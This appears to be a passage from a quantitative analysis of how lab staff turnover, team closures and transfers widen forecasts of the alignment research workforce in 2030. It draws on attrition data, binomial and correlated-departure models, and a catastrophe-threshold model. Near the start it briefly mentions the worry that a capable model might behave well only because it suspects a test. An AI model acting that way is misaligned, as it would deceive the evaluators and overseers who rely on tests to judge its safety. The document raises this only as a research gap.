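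This result is impressive and covers real alignment problems, but the researchers had already identified the failures and found ways to measure them. An agent with a reliable score can try many methods and keep whichever works best. Nobody has a reliable score for the failures that worry people most, such as a capable model that behaves well only because it suspects a test. Success on small models may also not carry over to the largest ones.

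Someone still has to decide which problems the agents should work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested that kind of judgement on 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best AI model agreed with experts about which proposal was better 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. In 95 percent of attempts, random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 percent, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance.

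Newer models have not done better. Sarah Wang repeated the test with three of them in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two scored close to chance and one scored below it. At least on this test, the ability to choose good safety research does not seem to be improving along with general ability.

The test uses the experts' opinions as the right answers, but nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which produced useful results. The experts' judgement could be poor in such a young field, so a model that disagrees with them could be right. Still, a lab would need some evidence that a model chooses well before letting it choose projects, and this study provides none.

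Outsiders also know little about how much agents speed up research overall. Anthropic gave the evaluator METR extensive access to study the question, but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even someone with full access would not have a known speedup to multiply headcount by.

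### Whether a departure matters more or less

Suppose one researcher leaves a team of 100 that has OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday. Before the departure, the team gets 410 workdays of labour on a normal day, generously assuming that an agent-workday is worth as much as a human one.

If the other 99 can direct that person's agents in addition to their own, the team loses one workday out of 410, or 0.24 percent of its output. That is about a quarter of the 1 percent it would lose without agents, which is also the drop in headcount. If nobody has time to direct the agents, they stop doing useful work and the team loses 4.1 workdays, or 1 percent. The percentage is then the same as without agents, but the field loses about four times as much work.

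Whitfill and Wu's model includes the first possibility in an extreme form, with an AI that can fully replace a human researcher. They calculate total labour as the number of people plus AI copies that a lab can run. With 25 people and 1,000 copies, one resignation would reduce labour by about 0.1 percent. Turnover would hardly matter, and safety research would depend almost entirely on how much compute the lab gave it.

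*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a more cautious assumption. It divides research into tasks AI can do and tasks only people can do, and treats the two as complements. Progress that makes agents cheaper to run gives a lab more of the labour it already has in abundance. A team depends less on its people only when agents become capable of tasks that previously needed a person. If agents keep getting cheaper but cannot choose good projects, the people who can choose them become the bottleneck.

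The *TASTE* results suggest that alignment research is currently closer to this second picture, though the experiments by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues show that the first already fits some of the work. Safety teams should now find it easier to replace someone who mostly ran experiments with a clear measure of success. Someone who could recognise a misleading result or tell that a line of research was going nowhere will probably be harder to replace than before, because hundreds of agents may depend on that person's decisions.

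The company also decides what the agents work on. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants automated research to focus on finding new insights into alignment and making the case that each more capable model is safe, according to The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay*. In Anthropic's sample week, by contrast, about 88 percent of the compute for AI-driven research went to work the company did not count as safety. If Anthropic cut safety's share from 12 percent to 6, its safety researchers would lose half their agents' compute even if none of them resigned. If it doubled the share, they might have more agents than they had time to supervise.

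This makes it important to know who leaves. Suppose a team of 25 relies on five people to choose projects and check the results. If one of the five resigns, headcount falls by 4 percent but the team loses a fifth of its capacity to direct agents. Losing one of the other 20 reduces headcount by the same amount but may hardly slow the team down.

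## Individual departures and shocks to a whole team

A team's headcount is much easier to predict if its members leave for separate reasons than if a shared reason, such as a change in the company's plans, can make half the team leave in one year. To tell which is true of the frontier labs, a forecaster first needs to know how many people leave in a normal year.

### Ordinary attrition at the labs

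The best-known figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which used LinkedIn profiles to estimate what share of new employees were still at each company two years later. If people leave at a constant rate, the two-year figure converts to a yearly one:

yearly leaving rate = 1 − √(two-year retention)

OpenAI's retention was 67 percent, so about 18 percent of its staff would leave each year.

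*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports a different measure, which compares how many people join a lab with how many leave. The measure comes from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks researchers and engineers. Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* gives a similar ratio, which SignalFire calculated for engineers only.

| Company | Two-year retention | Implied yearly leaving rate | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Engineers hired per engineer lost (SignalFire) |
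|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 | 2.68 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 | 1.17 (all of Google) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 | 2.18 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 | 2.07 |

Zeki's figure for Google DeepMind is from the third quarter of 2026, and the others are from 2025. DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023, so a lab's position can change a lot in three years.

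The two sets of ratios are too far apart to be measuring the same thing. Both also depend heavily on growth, because a company that stays the same size has a ratio of 1 however loyal its staff are. If the growth rate is known, the leaving rate can be recovered:

leavers as a share of starting staff = growth rate ÷ (ratio − 1)

Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 97 percent a year at OpenAI and 152 percent at Anthropic since 2022. Combining these growth rates with Zeki's ratios gives leaving rates of about 21 percent and 7 percent, fairly close to those implied by the retention figures. With SignalFire's ratio of 2.68, Anthropic would lose the equivalent of 90 percent of its starting staff every year, which is hard to reconcile with SignalFire's own retention rate. The retention rates are therefore a safer basis for a forecast than either source's ratios.

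The retention figures still have serious limits. They cover whole companies, including sales and recruitment, and describe people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, so more than four fifths of its current staff joined too late to be in the data.

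LinkedIn profiles can also be slow to show that someone has stopped working. Google DeepMind reportedly bars some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months, during which they draw a salary but do no work (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Outsiders can't check SignalFire's figures because its data are private. The firm also invests in AI start-ups and uses its data to help them recruit, though that is no reason to think the figures are wrong.

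The 2026 edition of the same study has no new retention rates for the labs, but it puts yearly attrition among engineers at about 9 percent across twelve large technology companies, including Meta (SignalFire, 2026). This is less than half of the 20 percent implied by Meta's two-year retention. New employees probably leave more often than long-serving ones, and engineers leave less often than sales or design staff. So 18 percent may well be too high for an established group of researchers at OpenAI.

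No published retention rate covers safety teams alone. Zeki's data include 20,900 people at ten companies, and the 85 alignment researchers whom McAleese counted at three labs would be 0.4 percent of them. Rates can differ between specialties within one lab. Over the past year, people who worked on language models and related systems made up 19.2 percent of DeepMind's departures but 15.6 percent of its hires. Safety researchers could stay longer than their colleagues because they care about the work, or leave sooner because they are more likely to object to what the company does.

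### What independent departures would look like

Suppose that each member of a team of 30 has an 18 percent chance of leaving in a given year, and that nobody's decision affects anyone else's. The number of leavers then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 30 tosses of a biased coin:

expected leavers = np = 30 × 0.18 ≈ 5.4

standard deviation = √(np(1 − p)) ≈ 2.1

Here n is the size of the team and p is the chance that one person leaves. Between two and ten people would leave in about 97 percent of years. Fourteen or more would leave about once in 3,000 years, a probability of roughly 0.0003 in any given year.

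Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to about 16 in 2024. Goldman published the estimate that August, so the group had lost about 14 people in less than a year. If the estimate is taken at face value, independent departures at OpenAI's normal rate almost certainly don't explain the drop.

The numbers are approximate, but the errors are too small to change the result. If the group had shrunk from 28 people to 17, the probability of that many people leaving independently would still be under 1 percent. If the group also hired people during this period, more than 14 must have left, which would strengthen the case against independence.

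The case attracted attention because it was extreme, and someone who watches enough teams will eventually see an unusual year in one of them. But even if outsiders could have noticed such a loss in any of 20 similar teams, the chance of at least one would still be only about 0.6 percent.

A higher normal leaving rate is a more serious alternative explanation. If 30 percent of such a team left in an ordinary year, the chance of losing 14 or more people would be 4 percent, and the chance that at least one of 20 such teams lost that many would be 56 percent, even without a shared cause. However, the other 19 teams would also have to lose 30 percent of their people a year, well over twice the rate that SignalFire's data imply for Anthropic and DeepMind.

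A single year's figures for one team cannot show whether the team always loses people quickly or had one very bad year. The difference affects projections because a permanently high leaving rate would lower the central estimate as well as widen the range. Counts of the same team over several years could tell the two cases apart, but OpenAI has not published any.

Some losses that sound dramatic are consistent with ordinary attrition. Nolan's 2026 article describes heavy losses from the DeepMind team behind AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes. Thirteen of the 29 named authors on the 2021 AlphaFold2 paper have since left. At DeepMind's implied attrition rate of 12 percent a year, about 13 of 29 people would be expected to leave in five years.

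### Shared causes

Departures can have a shared cause even if nobody coordinates them. Kokotajlo thought people at OpenAI were giving up one by one, but they were reacting to the same change in the company's direction. A small addition to the binomial variance allows for this:

Var = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The new term r is the correlation between any two colleagues' decisions to stay or leave. At r = 0 the decisions are independent, and at r = 1 either everyone leaves or everyone stays. At r = 0.2, if one person leaves, the chance that any given colleague leaves in the same year is about 35 percent, rather than 18 percent.

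For a team of 30, a correlation of 0.2 multiplies the variance by 6.8 and raises the standard deviation from 2.1 to about 5.5, while the expected number of leavers stays at 5.4. The next table shows how much even weak correlations change the distribution of departures. Its last two columns assume that the leaving rate varies from year to year, following a beta distribution (which covers values between 0 and 1) with a mean of 18 percent.

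| Correlation r | Standard deviation | Chance that 14 or more leave | Chance that nobody leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 3.3 | 2% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 5% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 5.5 | 10% | 18% |

A correlation of only 0.05 between departures makes a loss like OpenAI's about sixty times as likely as it would be if people left independently. Years with very few departures also become more common, so a forecaster shouldn't conclude that a team is stable just because everyone stayed for a year.

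Nobody has measured r for a safety team, so 0.2 is only an illustration, but it seems plausible because people have often left the labs together. Mira Murati had recruited 20 people from OpenAI before announcing a rival start-up in February 2025. When John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two fellow AlphaFold researchers soon followed. The AlphaFold2 authors may have left at a normal rate over five years, but some of them left close together.

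Management can produce the same pattern with one decision, as OpenAI did when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. Public protest may be another cause. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi credits Jacob Coxon's resignation with setting off a "preference cascade", in which people who had kept their doubts to themselves speak up once others do. If so, a resignation can raise r even when the person resigning never worked on safety.

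Some clusters are harder to interpret. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* argues that any one of three exits from OpenAI in the summer of 2026 could have been normal turnover, but that three leaders leaving within weeks of each other raises a bigger question. This is an informal version of the test above. But the three had quite different jobs, and TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a count of twelve executives who had left OpenAI that year. The shared cause could have been something affecting the whole company rather than its treatment of safety.

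The next shared cause of departures may be financial and have a predictable date. Anthropic's listing allowed eligible staff to sell up to 10 percent of their shares from the first day of trading, and allows them to sell a further 35 percent once the company publishes its annual results for 2026. Many people who have been waiting until they could afford to leave will be able to do so at the same time. Others will stay for shares they have not yet earned, so the size of the effect is hard to guess. A forecaster could still reasonably assume a higher r for Anthropic in 2027.

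Population biologists make the same distinction when they estimate how likely a species is to die out. *Density-Dependent Demographic Variation Determines Extinction Rate of Experimental Populations* separates chance events that affect individuals independently from changes in the environment. A predator catching one animal is an example of the first, and a drought that harms the whole population is an example of the second. The first kind of randomness matters less as a population grows, a result for which *Integrating the underlying structure of stochasticity into community ecology* cites the ecologist Russell Lande, among others. A bad year does not average out this way, because it harms larger populations too.

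Dividing the earlier formula by n² shows the parallel:

variance of the share who leave = p(1 − p)[r + (1 − r)/n]

Growth makes a team less vulnerable to many people happening to leave at once, but hardly less vulnerable to a bad decision by its managers, because the term (1 − r)/n shrinks as the team grows and r does not. If people decide independently, going from 30 people to 300 cuts the standard deviation of the share who leave from 7 percentage points to about 2. With r = 0.2, the same growth cuts it only from about 18 points to 17.

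The comparison probably overstates the danger for large groups. Three hundred people at a lab have different managers and projects, so their decisions to leave should be less correlated than those of 30 people on one team. Decisions across the whole field should be even less correlated, because people work for many different employers.

### How often labs close teams

A closure is the clearest kind of team-level shock, and the events since 2023 give a rough idea of how often one happens. OpenAI closed Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, and reportedly also Preparedness. No closures are known at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. From January 2023 to early December 2026, the three labs together provide 11.8 lab-years of observation, where a lab-year is one lab watched for one year:

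4 closures ÷ 11.8 lab-years ≈ 0.34 closures per lab per year

The rate is very uncertain because there are so few closures. If closures occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95 percent interval is 0.09 to 0.87 closures per lab per year. The low end is about one closure per lab every eleven years.

The number of closures also depends on how a closure is defined. OpenAI denies having disbanded Preparedness, and told TNW that the leaders of its cyber, biological and AI self-improvement work all report to its head of safety. TNW counts Preparedness as the third safety structure that OpenAI has taken apart, but leaves out Mission Alignment. The July 2026 reorganisation, covered in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026), is another borderline case because it changed who led the safety teams without obviously closing any.

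| Events counted | Closures | Rate per lab-year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed closures | 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.74 |
| Also Preparedness | 4 | 0.34 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
| Also the July 2026 reorganisation | 5 | 0.42 | 0.14 to 0.99 |

These choices change the estimate by less than the width of any interval. Adding Meta and xAI as labs with no closures would lower the main estimate to about 0.2, but that would treat a lack of news as evidence of stability.

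A larger problem is that all four closures happened at OpenAI. If all three labs had the same closure rate, four independent closures would all fall at one lab only 1 time in 27. OpenAI's rate is about 1.0 a year, with an interval of 0.28 to 2.6. Anthropic and DeepMind together have had no closures in 7.9 lab-years, which is compatible with any rate up to 0.47 a year. The pooled rate of 0.34 is therefore probably much too low for OpenAI and too high for the other two.

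Using each lab's own record would go too far the other way, because it would imply that Anthropic can never close a team. A common compromise is to pull each lab's rate part of the way towards the average. For example, a forecaster could give the average as much weight as three years of a lab's own history:

lab's rate = (its closures + 3 × 0.34) ÷ (its years observed + 3)

This gives about 0.72 closures a year for OpenAI and 0.15 for each of the other two labs. The weight of three years is a judgement, and someone who thinks OpenAI's problems come from its particular leadership should choose a smaller one. The expected total for the three labs is about one closure a year whatever the weight, but the weight changes where closures are likely to happen. That matters because the labs employ different numbers of alignment researchers.

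A closure is also a poor guide to how many people a lab will lose. Only Superalignment's closure came with a large known loss of researchers. OpenAI transferred all seven members of Mission Alignment, and TNW found no sign that anyone lost a job because Preparedness closed. The former head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. If we count only closures with a large known loss, the rate drops to one in 11.8 lab-years, or about 0.08 a year.

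The past rate may also be a poor guide to OpenAI's future, because the company now has fewer separate safety teams to close. Once safety researchers work inside a larger research organisation, its managers can move them to other projects without closing a team, so the shocks could continue even if the number of closures falls to zero.

### Why increases belong in the same distribution

A model of team-level shocks should include decisions to create, enlarge and shrink teams as well as decisions to close them, because the same executives make all of these decisions as they divide up the same staff. OpenAI, for example, had set up the four teams it later closed. A forecaster who models only closures will predict that safety teams eventually disappear.

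In the largest shock on record, Anthropic moved more than 100 people into safety and security work. The move would have been hard to foresee since, according to Mathur, Dario Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted it.

A hypothetical lab has 60 alignment researchers. Each year it has a 10 percent chance of losing 20 of them in a closure and a 10 percent chance of gaining 50 through transfers, and otherwise nothing changes. In a model that includes only the closure, the expected change is a loss of two people a year, with a standard deviation of 6. In a model that includes both, it is a gain of three, with a standard deviation of about 17. Leaving out the transfers makes the central estimate too low and the range far too narrow.

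Increases and decreases may be linked over time. If Anthropic sends half of the transferred staff back to model development, a large loss in 2027 will follow the 2026 gain. News reports might well call that an exodus from safety work, although the lab would still have more safety staff than before the transfers.

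## How far lab turnover widens a projection

A sudden staffing change at one lab affects the field's total headcount in proportion to the lab's share of it. If a lab with a tenth of the workforce loses 40 percent of its alignment team, the total falls by 4 percent. One lab may grow while another shrinks, and how much these changes offset each other depends on how unequal the employers are in size.

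### Why a few large employers matter

Economists faced the same problem when they asked whether events at single companies, such as a strike or a successful product, can move a national economy. They usually answered no, because the shocks at millions of companies average out. If N companies are the same size and have independent shocks, the standard deviation of their total growth is that of one company's growth divided by √N. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix 2011) gives an example with a million equal companies whose growth has a standard deviation of 12 percent. National output would then vary by 0.012 percent a year, while real economies vary by around 1 percent.

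Real companies differ enormously in size. The sales of the 100 largest in the United States have averaged 29 percent of the country's output, and in 2000 Nokia alone contributed 1.6 percentage points of Finland's growth. Gabaix therefore replaces the number of companies with their shares of the total:

yearly variation in the total = s × √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …)

Here s is the standard deviation of the yearly shock to one employer, and each w is one employer's share of the total workforce. The shares are squared because the variances of independent shocks add up, and the variance each employer contributes grows with the square of its size. One employer with 10 percent of the workforce adds as much variance as 25 employers with 2 percent each, although the 25 together have five times as many staff.

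Gabaix tested the idea by measuring how far growth at each of the 100 largest US companies departed from the group's average. These departures, weighted by company size, accounted for about a third of the variation in the country's growth. The test can't fully rule out the reverse, that economy-wide events move some big companies more than others. But di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) found that the same mechanism helps explain why smaller countries have more volatile economies, and the alignment field is very small.

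The formula also requires that the parts of a big employer share shocks, unlike a collection of separate small employers. Gabaix gives the example of Walmart, which doesn't become much steadier by doubling its number of supermarkets, because the new ones are exposed to the same company-wide shocks. A lab's safety teams are also exposed to shared shocks, since one group of executives decides how many people they get.

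### How large a shock to assume

The calculations below use s = 40 percent. This is an assumption, because nobody has measured s for alignment teams.

Estimates of volatility in ordinary businesses vary widely. Gabaix cites 30 to 50 percent a year for sales and employment at individual plants, and 40 percent for the size of companies on the US stock market. He calculates 14 percent for employment at the 100 largest companies. An alignment team of a few dozen people is closer in size to a plant than to one of those 100 companies, so the higher figures are more likely to apply.

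Staff counts at the labs provide two rough checks. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to 16, a loss of 47 percent, but that was in an unusually bad year. McAleese's 2022 and 2025 estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic give a less selective comparison. Independent shocks of about 37 percent a year would produce the differences between the two sets of estimates.

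That is close to 40 percent, but three labs are a tiny sample. McAleese's headcounts were also guesses, and errors in them make the labs look more volatile than they were. The true value of s could well be 20 percent. The yearly figures for lab shocks below are proportional to s, so halving s would halve them.

### The answer depends on who counts

McAleese's first published total for 2025 was 620 FTEs, with 30 at Google DeepMind, 40 at Anthropic, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The yearly effect of shocks at these four labs is:

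40% × √(30² + 40² + 15² + 5²) ÷ 620 ≈ 3.4%

Now replace OpenAI's 15 with the 200 people whom Zico Kolter gave in testimony, which raises the field's total to 805:

40% × √(30² + 40² + 200² + 5²) ÷ 805 ≈ 10%

OpenAI accounts for 94 percent of the sum under the second square root, so almost all of the uncertainty about lab turnover in this version comes from OpenAI.

The 200 safety staff are not all alignment researchers, because the testimony in *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* also covered several other groups. Kolter, who also leads a panel that can halt OpenAI's releases, told the Associated Press that the panel's concerns were "not just" existential, according to Fortune (2025). Those concerns include chatbots that harm people's mental health. OpenAI probably has between 15 and 200 alignment researchers, so the next table includes two values in between. Its last column gives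 the effect over five years if the shocks are independent and lasting.

| People counted at OpenAI | Field total | Effect of lab shocks in one year | Effect over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 620 | 3.4% | 8% |
| 50 | 655 | 4.3% | 10% |
| 100 | 705 | 6.3% | 14% |
| 200 | 805 | 10% | 23% |

The bottom row counts all of OpenAI's safety staff but only the researchers at other labs. Correcting this inconsistency would not necessarily lower the result. If Google DeepMind and Anthropic also had 200 safety staff each, the yearly effect would rise to 12 percent, because three large employers would then dominate the field.

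However, a larger team may be steadier. Gabaix discusses evidence that volatility falls slightly with size, roughly in inverse proportion to the sixth root of size. If a team of 15 has yearly shocks of 40 percent, a team of 200 would have shocks of about 26 percent under that rule, and the yearly effect in the bottom row would drop from 10 to 7 percent.

The labs' shares may also have changed since McAleese's count. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's whole workforce grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If its 40 alignment researchers had grown at the same rate, they would now number about 225. With everyone else's numbers unchanged, lab shocks would then move the total by about 11 percent a year, even with OpenAI counted at 15 researchers again. These are upper guesses, because alignment hiring may have lagged far behind sales and engineering. Still, they show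 that the field could be highly concentrated even without counting OpenAI's policy staff as researchers.

In the 620 count, employers outside the labs are the main source of instability. The largest employer is the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 people. A 40 percent shock to its staff, perhaps after a change of government, would move the field by 3.2 percent, almost as much as the typical effect of all four labs combined. If every employer outside the labs had independent shocks of the same size, together they would move the total by about 6 percent a year. Someone who accepts this narrow count and worries about turnover should probably pay more attention to grants and government budgets than to OpenAI.

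### The range for 2030

Over five years, independent shocks partly cancel, so their combined effect grows with the square root of time:

3.4% × √5 ≈ 8%

10% × √5 ≈ 23%

This assumes that shocks last, so later growth starts from the new level. For example, a lab that loses ten researchers in 2026 grows from the smaller team afterward and doesn't rehire to catch up.

The growth rate is uncertain too. The plain projection used 21 percent a year, with 16 and 26 percent as alternatives. Growth of 26 percent makes the 2030 total 22 percent higher, and growth of 16 percent makes it 19 percent lower. Treating five points as one standard deviation therefore gives an uncertainty of about 21 percent of the 2030 total. If errors in the trend are unrelated to the lab shocks, the two combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

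√(21² + 8²) ≈ 22%

√(21² + 23²) ≈ 31%

In the first case, an 8 percent uncertainty adds only about one point to the existing 21 percent, because squaring the two errors gives the larger one much more weight. In the second case, the lab shocks are slightly larger than the trend error and add ten points.

The next table converts these percentages to headcounts. Each range should contain the true total 90 percent of the time, if the assumptions are right and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

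| Starting count | Central projection for 2030 | 90% range from the trend alone | 90% range with lab shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 1,608 | 1,140 to 2,260 | 1,120 to 2,310 |
| 805 | 2,088 | 1,490 to 2,930 | 1,260 to 3,470 |

Lab turnover makes the first range about 7 percent wider, which few readers of a forecast would notice, and the second about 50 percent wider. The ends of the second range are the least reliable figures in the table because, as Gabaix points out, a total made up of a few large units usually doesn't follow a bell curve. One closure or one large transfer could put the true figure well outside the range.

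The comparison also depends on treating five points as one standard deviation. A forecaster who is more confident about growth, and thinks 16 and 26 percent are two standard deviations away, has a trend uncertainty of only about 10 percent. Lab shocks would more than double that forecaster's range, compared with widening it by about a quarter when five points is one standard deviation.

### Objections to widening the range

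Many researchers who leave one lab join another, and those moves cancel in the field's total. This is a serious objection to the formula, which treats shocks to different labs as independent, whereas a move from OpenAI to Anthropic affects the two labs in opposite directions. A rough guess was that 65 percent of the ten people named as leaving OpenAI by August 2024 still do alignment research. If the same share of every lab's losses stays in the field, a 40 percent shock to a lab should count as only 14 percent when calculating the total. The combined uncertainty for 2030 then falls to about 21 percent in the first case and 22 percent in the second, so widening the range is hardly worthwhile.

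The objection doesn't apply when a company moves its own staff into or out of alignment work, because that changes the field's total with no matching change at another lab. Outsiders can't tell what share of the shocks are such transfers. Some reorganisations barely change anyone's work. TNW offers a favourable reading of OpenAI's decision to split up Preparedness, in which risk analysts simply moved closer to the engineers building the systems. So s should be the typical change a lab causes in alignment research across the whole field, which is probably between 14 and 40 percent.

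A forecaster could also count turnover twice, by adding it to a range based on past forecast errors, which already reflect the turnover in those years. The range used here has less of this problem because its five points come mostly from different ways of reconstructing the field's past size, and McAleese's reconstruction smooths out the ups and downs at the labs. Real forecast errors would be a better basis, but only one forecast has reached its target date. Once its low starting point is corrected, its error after three years is 4 percent. Lab shocks of 3.4 percent a year would typically cause an error of about 6 percent over that time, so the result is compatible with the first case. It can't test the second, because McAleese's count never included OpenAI's 200.

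That forecast was also too low, which is a fair reply to anyone who wants to lower the central projection because of the news from OpenAI. It is a weaker argument against widening the range, because a wider range extends upwards as well as downwards.

The objection about counting errors is harder to answer. A reader of McAleese's analysis suspected an undercount of 50 to 100 percent. Suppose, roughly in line with that suspicion, that the starting count is uncertain by 40 percent. Combined with the uncertainty in the trend, that makes the 2030 total uncertain by 45 percent before lab turnover is included. Adding the lab shocks raises the figure to 46 percent in the first case and 51 percent in the second. A careful count today would therefore improve an estimate of the number of researchers in 2030 much more than any model of resignations would.

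Most of the counting error cancels when projecting only the field's growth, but it still affects the labs' shares. If the field has 1,240 people and everyone the count missed works outside the labs, the yearly effect of lab shocks falls from 3.4 to 1.7 percent. If the missed people work at the labs, the effect rises, possibly by a lot.

### If shocks fade or arrive together

The figures of 22 and 31 percent depend on shocks being lasting and independent. The next table shows the effect of relaxing each assumption in turn. All its figures are combined uncertainties for the 2030 total, including uncertainty in the trend.

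| Assumption about lab shocks | Starting from 620 | Starting from 805 |
|---|---|---|
| No lab shocks | 21% | 21% |
| Independent and lasting | 22% | 31% |
| Independent, half of what remains fades each year | 21% | 24% |
| Independent, each lasts one year | 21% | 23% |
| Lasting, and identical at every lab | 24% | 37% |

Staffing shocks may fade, since labs might rehire after a bad year or send borrowed engineers back to their old teams. If they do, only the most recent shocks still matter in 2030, and most of the extra uncertainty disappears even if half of each shock survives the first year. The duration of staffing changes therefore matters almost as much as their size, and there is even less evidence about it. Even when a loss is temporary, the field loses the work those people would have done in the meantime, which a 2030 headcount doesn't show.

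Shocks that hit several labs at once have the opposite effect. The bottom row shows an extreme case, in which all four labs lose or gain the same percentage each year. The formula then becomes s times the sum of the labs' shares, without squaring them, because the changes don't cancel out. Gabaix found a correlation of only 0.03 between changes in employment at the largest US companies. Changes at frontier labs may well be more strongly correlated because the labs compete for the same people, who read the same news and often know one another.

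One idea that could link departures across labs is SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), which says that people at a frontier AI company who think it is recklessly building dangerous technology should leave at once and explain their concerns to the media and governments. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) argues against the writer Scott Alexander's rejection of the idea. Alexander would rather leave room for companies that care about safety to build powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safer. If many safety researchers accepted SURA in the same month, several labs could lose staff together. Those who became full-time campaigners would also be lost to the field, so the usual argument that moves between labs cancel out would not apply. There is no sign yet of departures on that scale.

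Shared shocks can also increase safety staffing. Mathur reports that Dario Amodei wants a law requiring companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they train new frontier models. Every lab would need staff for this work, although much of it would be testing and security. Competition for recruits could also increase staffing without a law. Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. This is an executive's account of his own company's influence, but if it is even partly right, a large increase in safety staff at one lab makes increases at others more likely.

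### If turnover lowers growth

Turnover would also lower the central projection if people began to leave the field faster than they did in the past. Each percentage point off the growth rate reduces the 2030 total by about 4 percent, so growth of 19 percent instead of 21 would give 1,480 people rather than 1,608, a reduction of 8 percent. This is as large as the five-year effect of lab shocks in the first case, but it always lowers the total.

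Only a fairly large change at the labs would cause this. One point of growth in a field of 620 is about six people a year. The four labs have 90 FTEs in that count, so they would have to lose 7 percent of their alignment staff to other kinds of work every year, on top of the losses that past growth already reflects. In the count of 805, where the labs employ 275 people, an extra 3 percent would be enough. Neither rate is implausible, but the reported departures don't establish either.

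Instability also lowers growth. A team that loses 40 percent of its staff and then grows by 40 percent ends up 16 percent smaller than it started. Across the whole field the effect is slight because the percentages are smaller, and even in the second case it lowers typical growth by only about half a percentage point a year.

### One transfer compared with a year of growth

The plain projection adds about 130 people to the field in 2026. Anthropic has decided to move more than 100 employees into safety and security work. If 100 of them became full-time alignment researchers, the field would grow by about 230 people that year, and its total would be 13 percent above the projection.

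Adding 100 researchers to a team of 40 would be an increase of 250 percent, more than six times the typical yearly shock assumed in the first case, and under a bell curve that should almost never happen. The most likely explanations are that Anthropic already had many more than 40 alignment researchers, and that much of the transfer is going to security and monitoring. If only 14 of the 100 do alignment research, the increase is 35 percent, which is ordinary under these assumptions. If 50 do, it is 125 percent, about three times the typical shock. The typical shock could also be larger than 40 percent.

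The effect on the 2030 headcount depends on how long the transfers last. If 50 people stay in alignment research and their team grows as fast as the field, the team will have about 107 people by 2030, or 7 percent of the projected total. If they stay but the team doesn't grow, the gain is 3 percent. If they return to their old jobs in January, when Anthropic plans to start training its next model, the 2030 headcount will be the same as if they had never moved.

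## What a wider range does to the estimated probability of catastrophe

Lab turnover widens the range for the 2030 headcount by 7 to 50 percent, depending on who counts as an alignment researcher. The effect on estimated risk depends on the catastrophe model. The simplest kind assumes that catastrophe follows if very capable AI arrives before researchers have done the amount of alignment research needed to make it safe.

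### A threshold for alignment effort

Call the effort required R and the effort researchers make E. Nobody knows either of them. If both are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and the errors in the two are unrelated, the probability of catastrophe is:

P = Φ((mR − mE) / √(sR² + sE²))

Here mR and sR are the mean and standard deviation of the natural logarithm of R, and mE and sE are the same for E. Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point, measured in standard deviations from the centre.

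Suppose that mR − mE is 1, so the median requirement is about 2.7 times the median effort. Suppose also that sR is 1.5, which means a 90 percent range from a twelfth of the median requirement to twelve times it. If sE is 0.2, then:

P = Φ(1 / √(1.5² + 0.2²)) = Φ(0.661) ≈ 74.6%

Doubling sE to 0.4 gives Φ(0.644), or about 74.0 percent, and changes the estimated risk by about half a percentage point. The change is small because most of the uncertainty is about how much research is needed, which contributes 2.25 under the square root in both cases. Uncertainty about effort, or how many people will do the research, grows only from 0.04 to 0.16.

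A wider range moves the estimated probability of catastrophe, P, towards 50 percent from either side. If a forecaster expects too little effort, the extra spread lowers the risk because it makes sufficient effort more likely, which may seem odd for a model of instability. The risk rises if the forecaster expects enough effort, since a shortfall becomes more likely. For example, when mR − mE is −1, doubling sE raises the risk from 25.4 to 26.0 percent.

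Whether a wider range raises or lowers the estimated risk depends on whether the forecaster holds the median or the average effort fixed. These figures hold the median fixed, and the pessimist's risk falls to 74.0 percent when sE doubles. The average of a lognormal quantity rises further above its median as the spread grows, so a forecaster who holds the average fixed has to lower the median by about 6 percent. The pessimist's risk then rises to 75.3 percent, though the change is less than one percentage point in both cases.

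### When the range matters more

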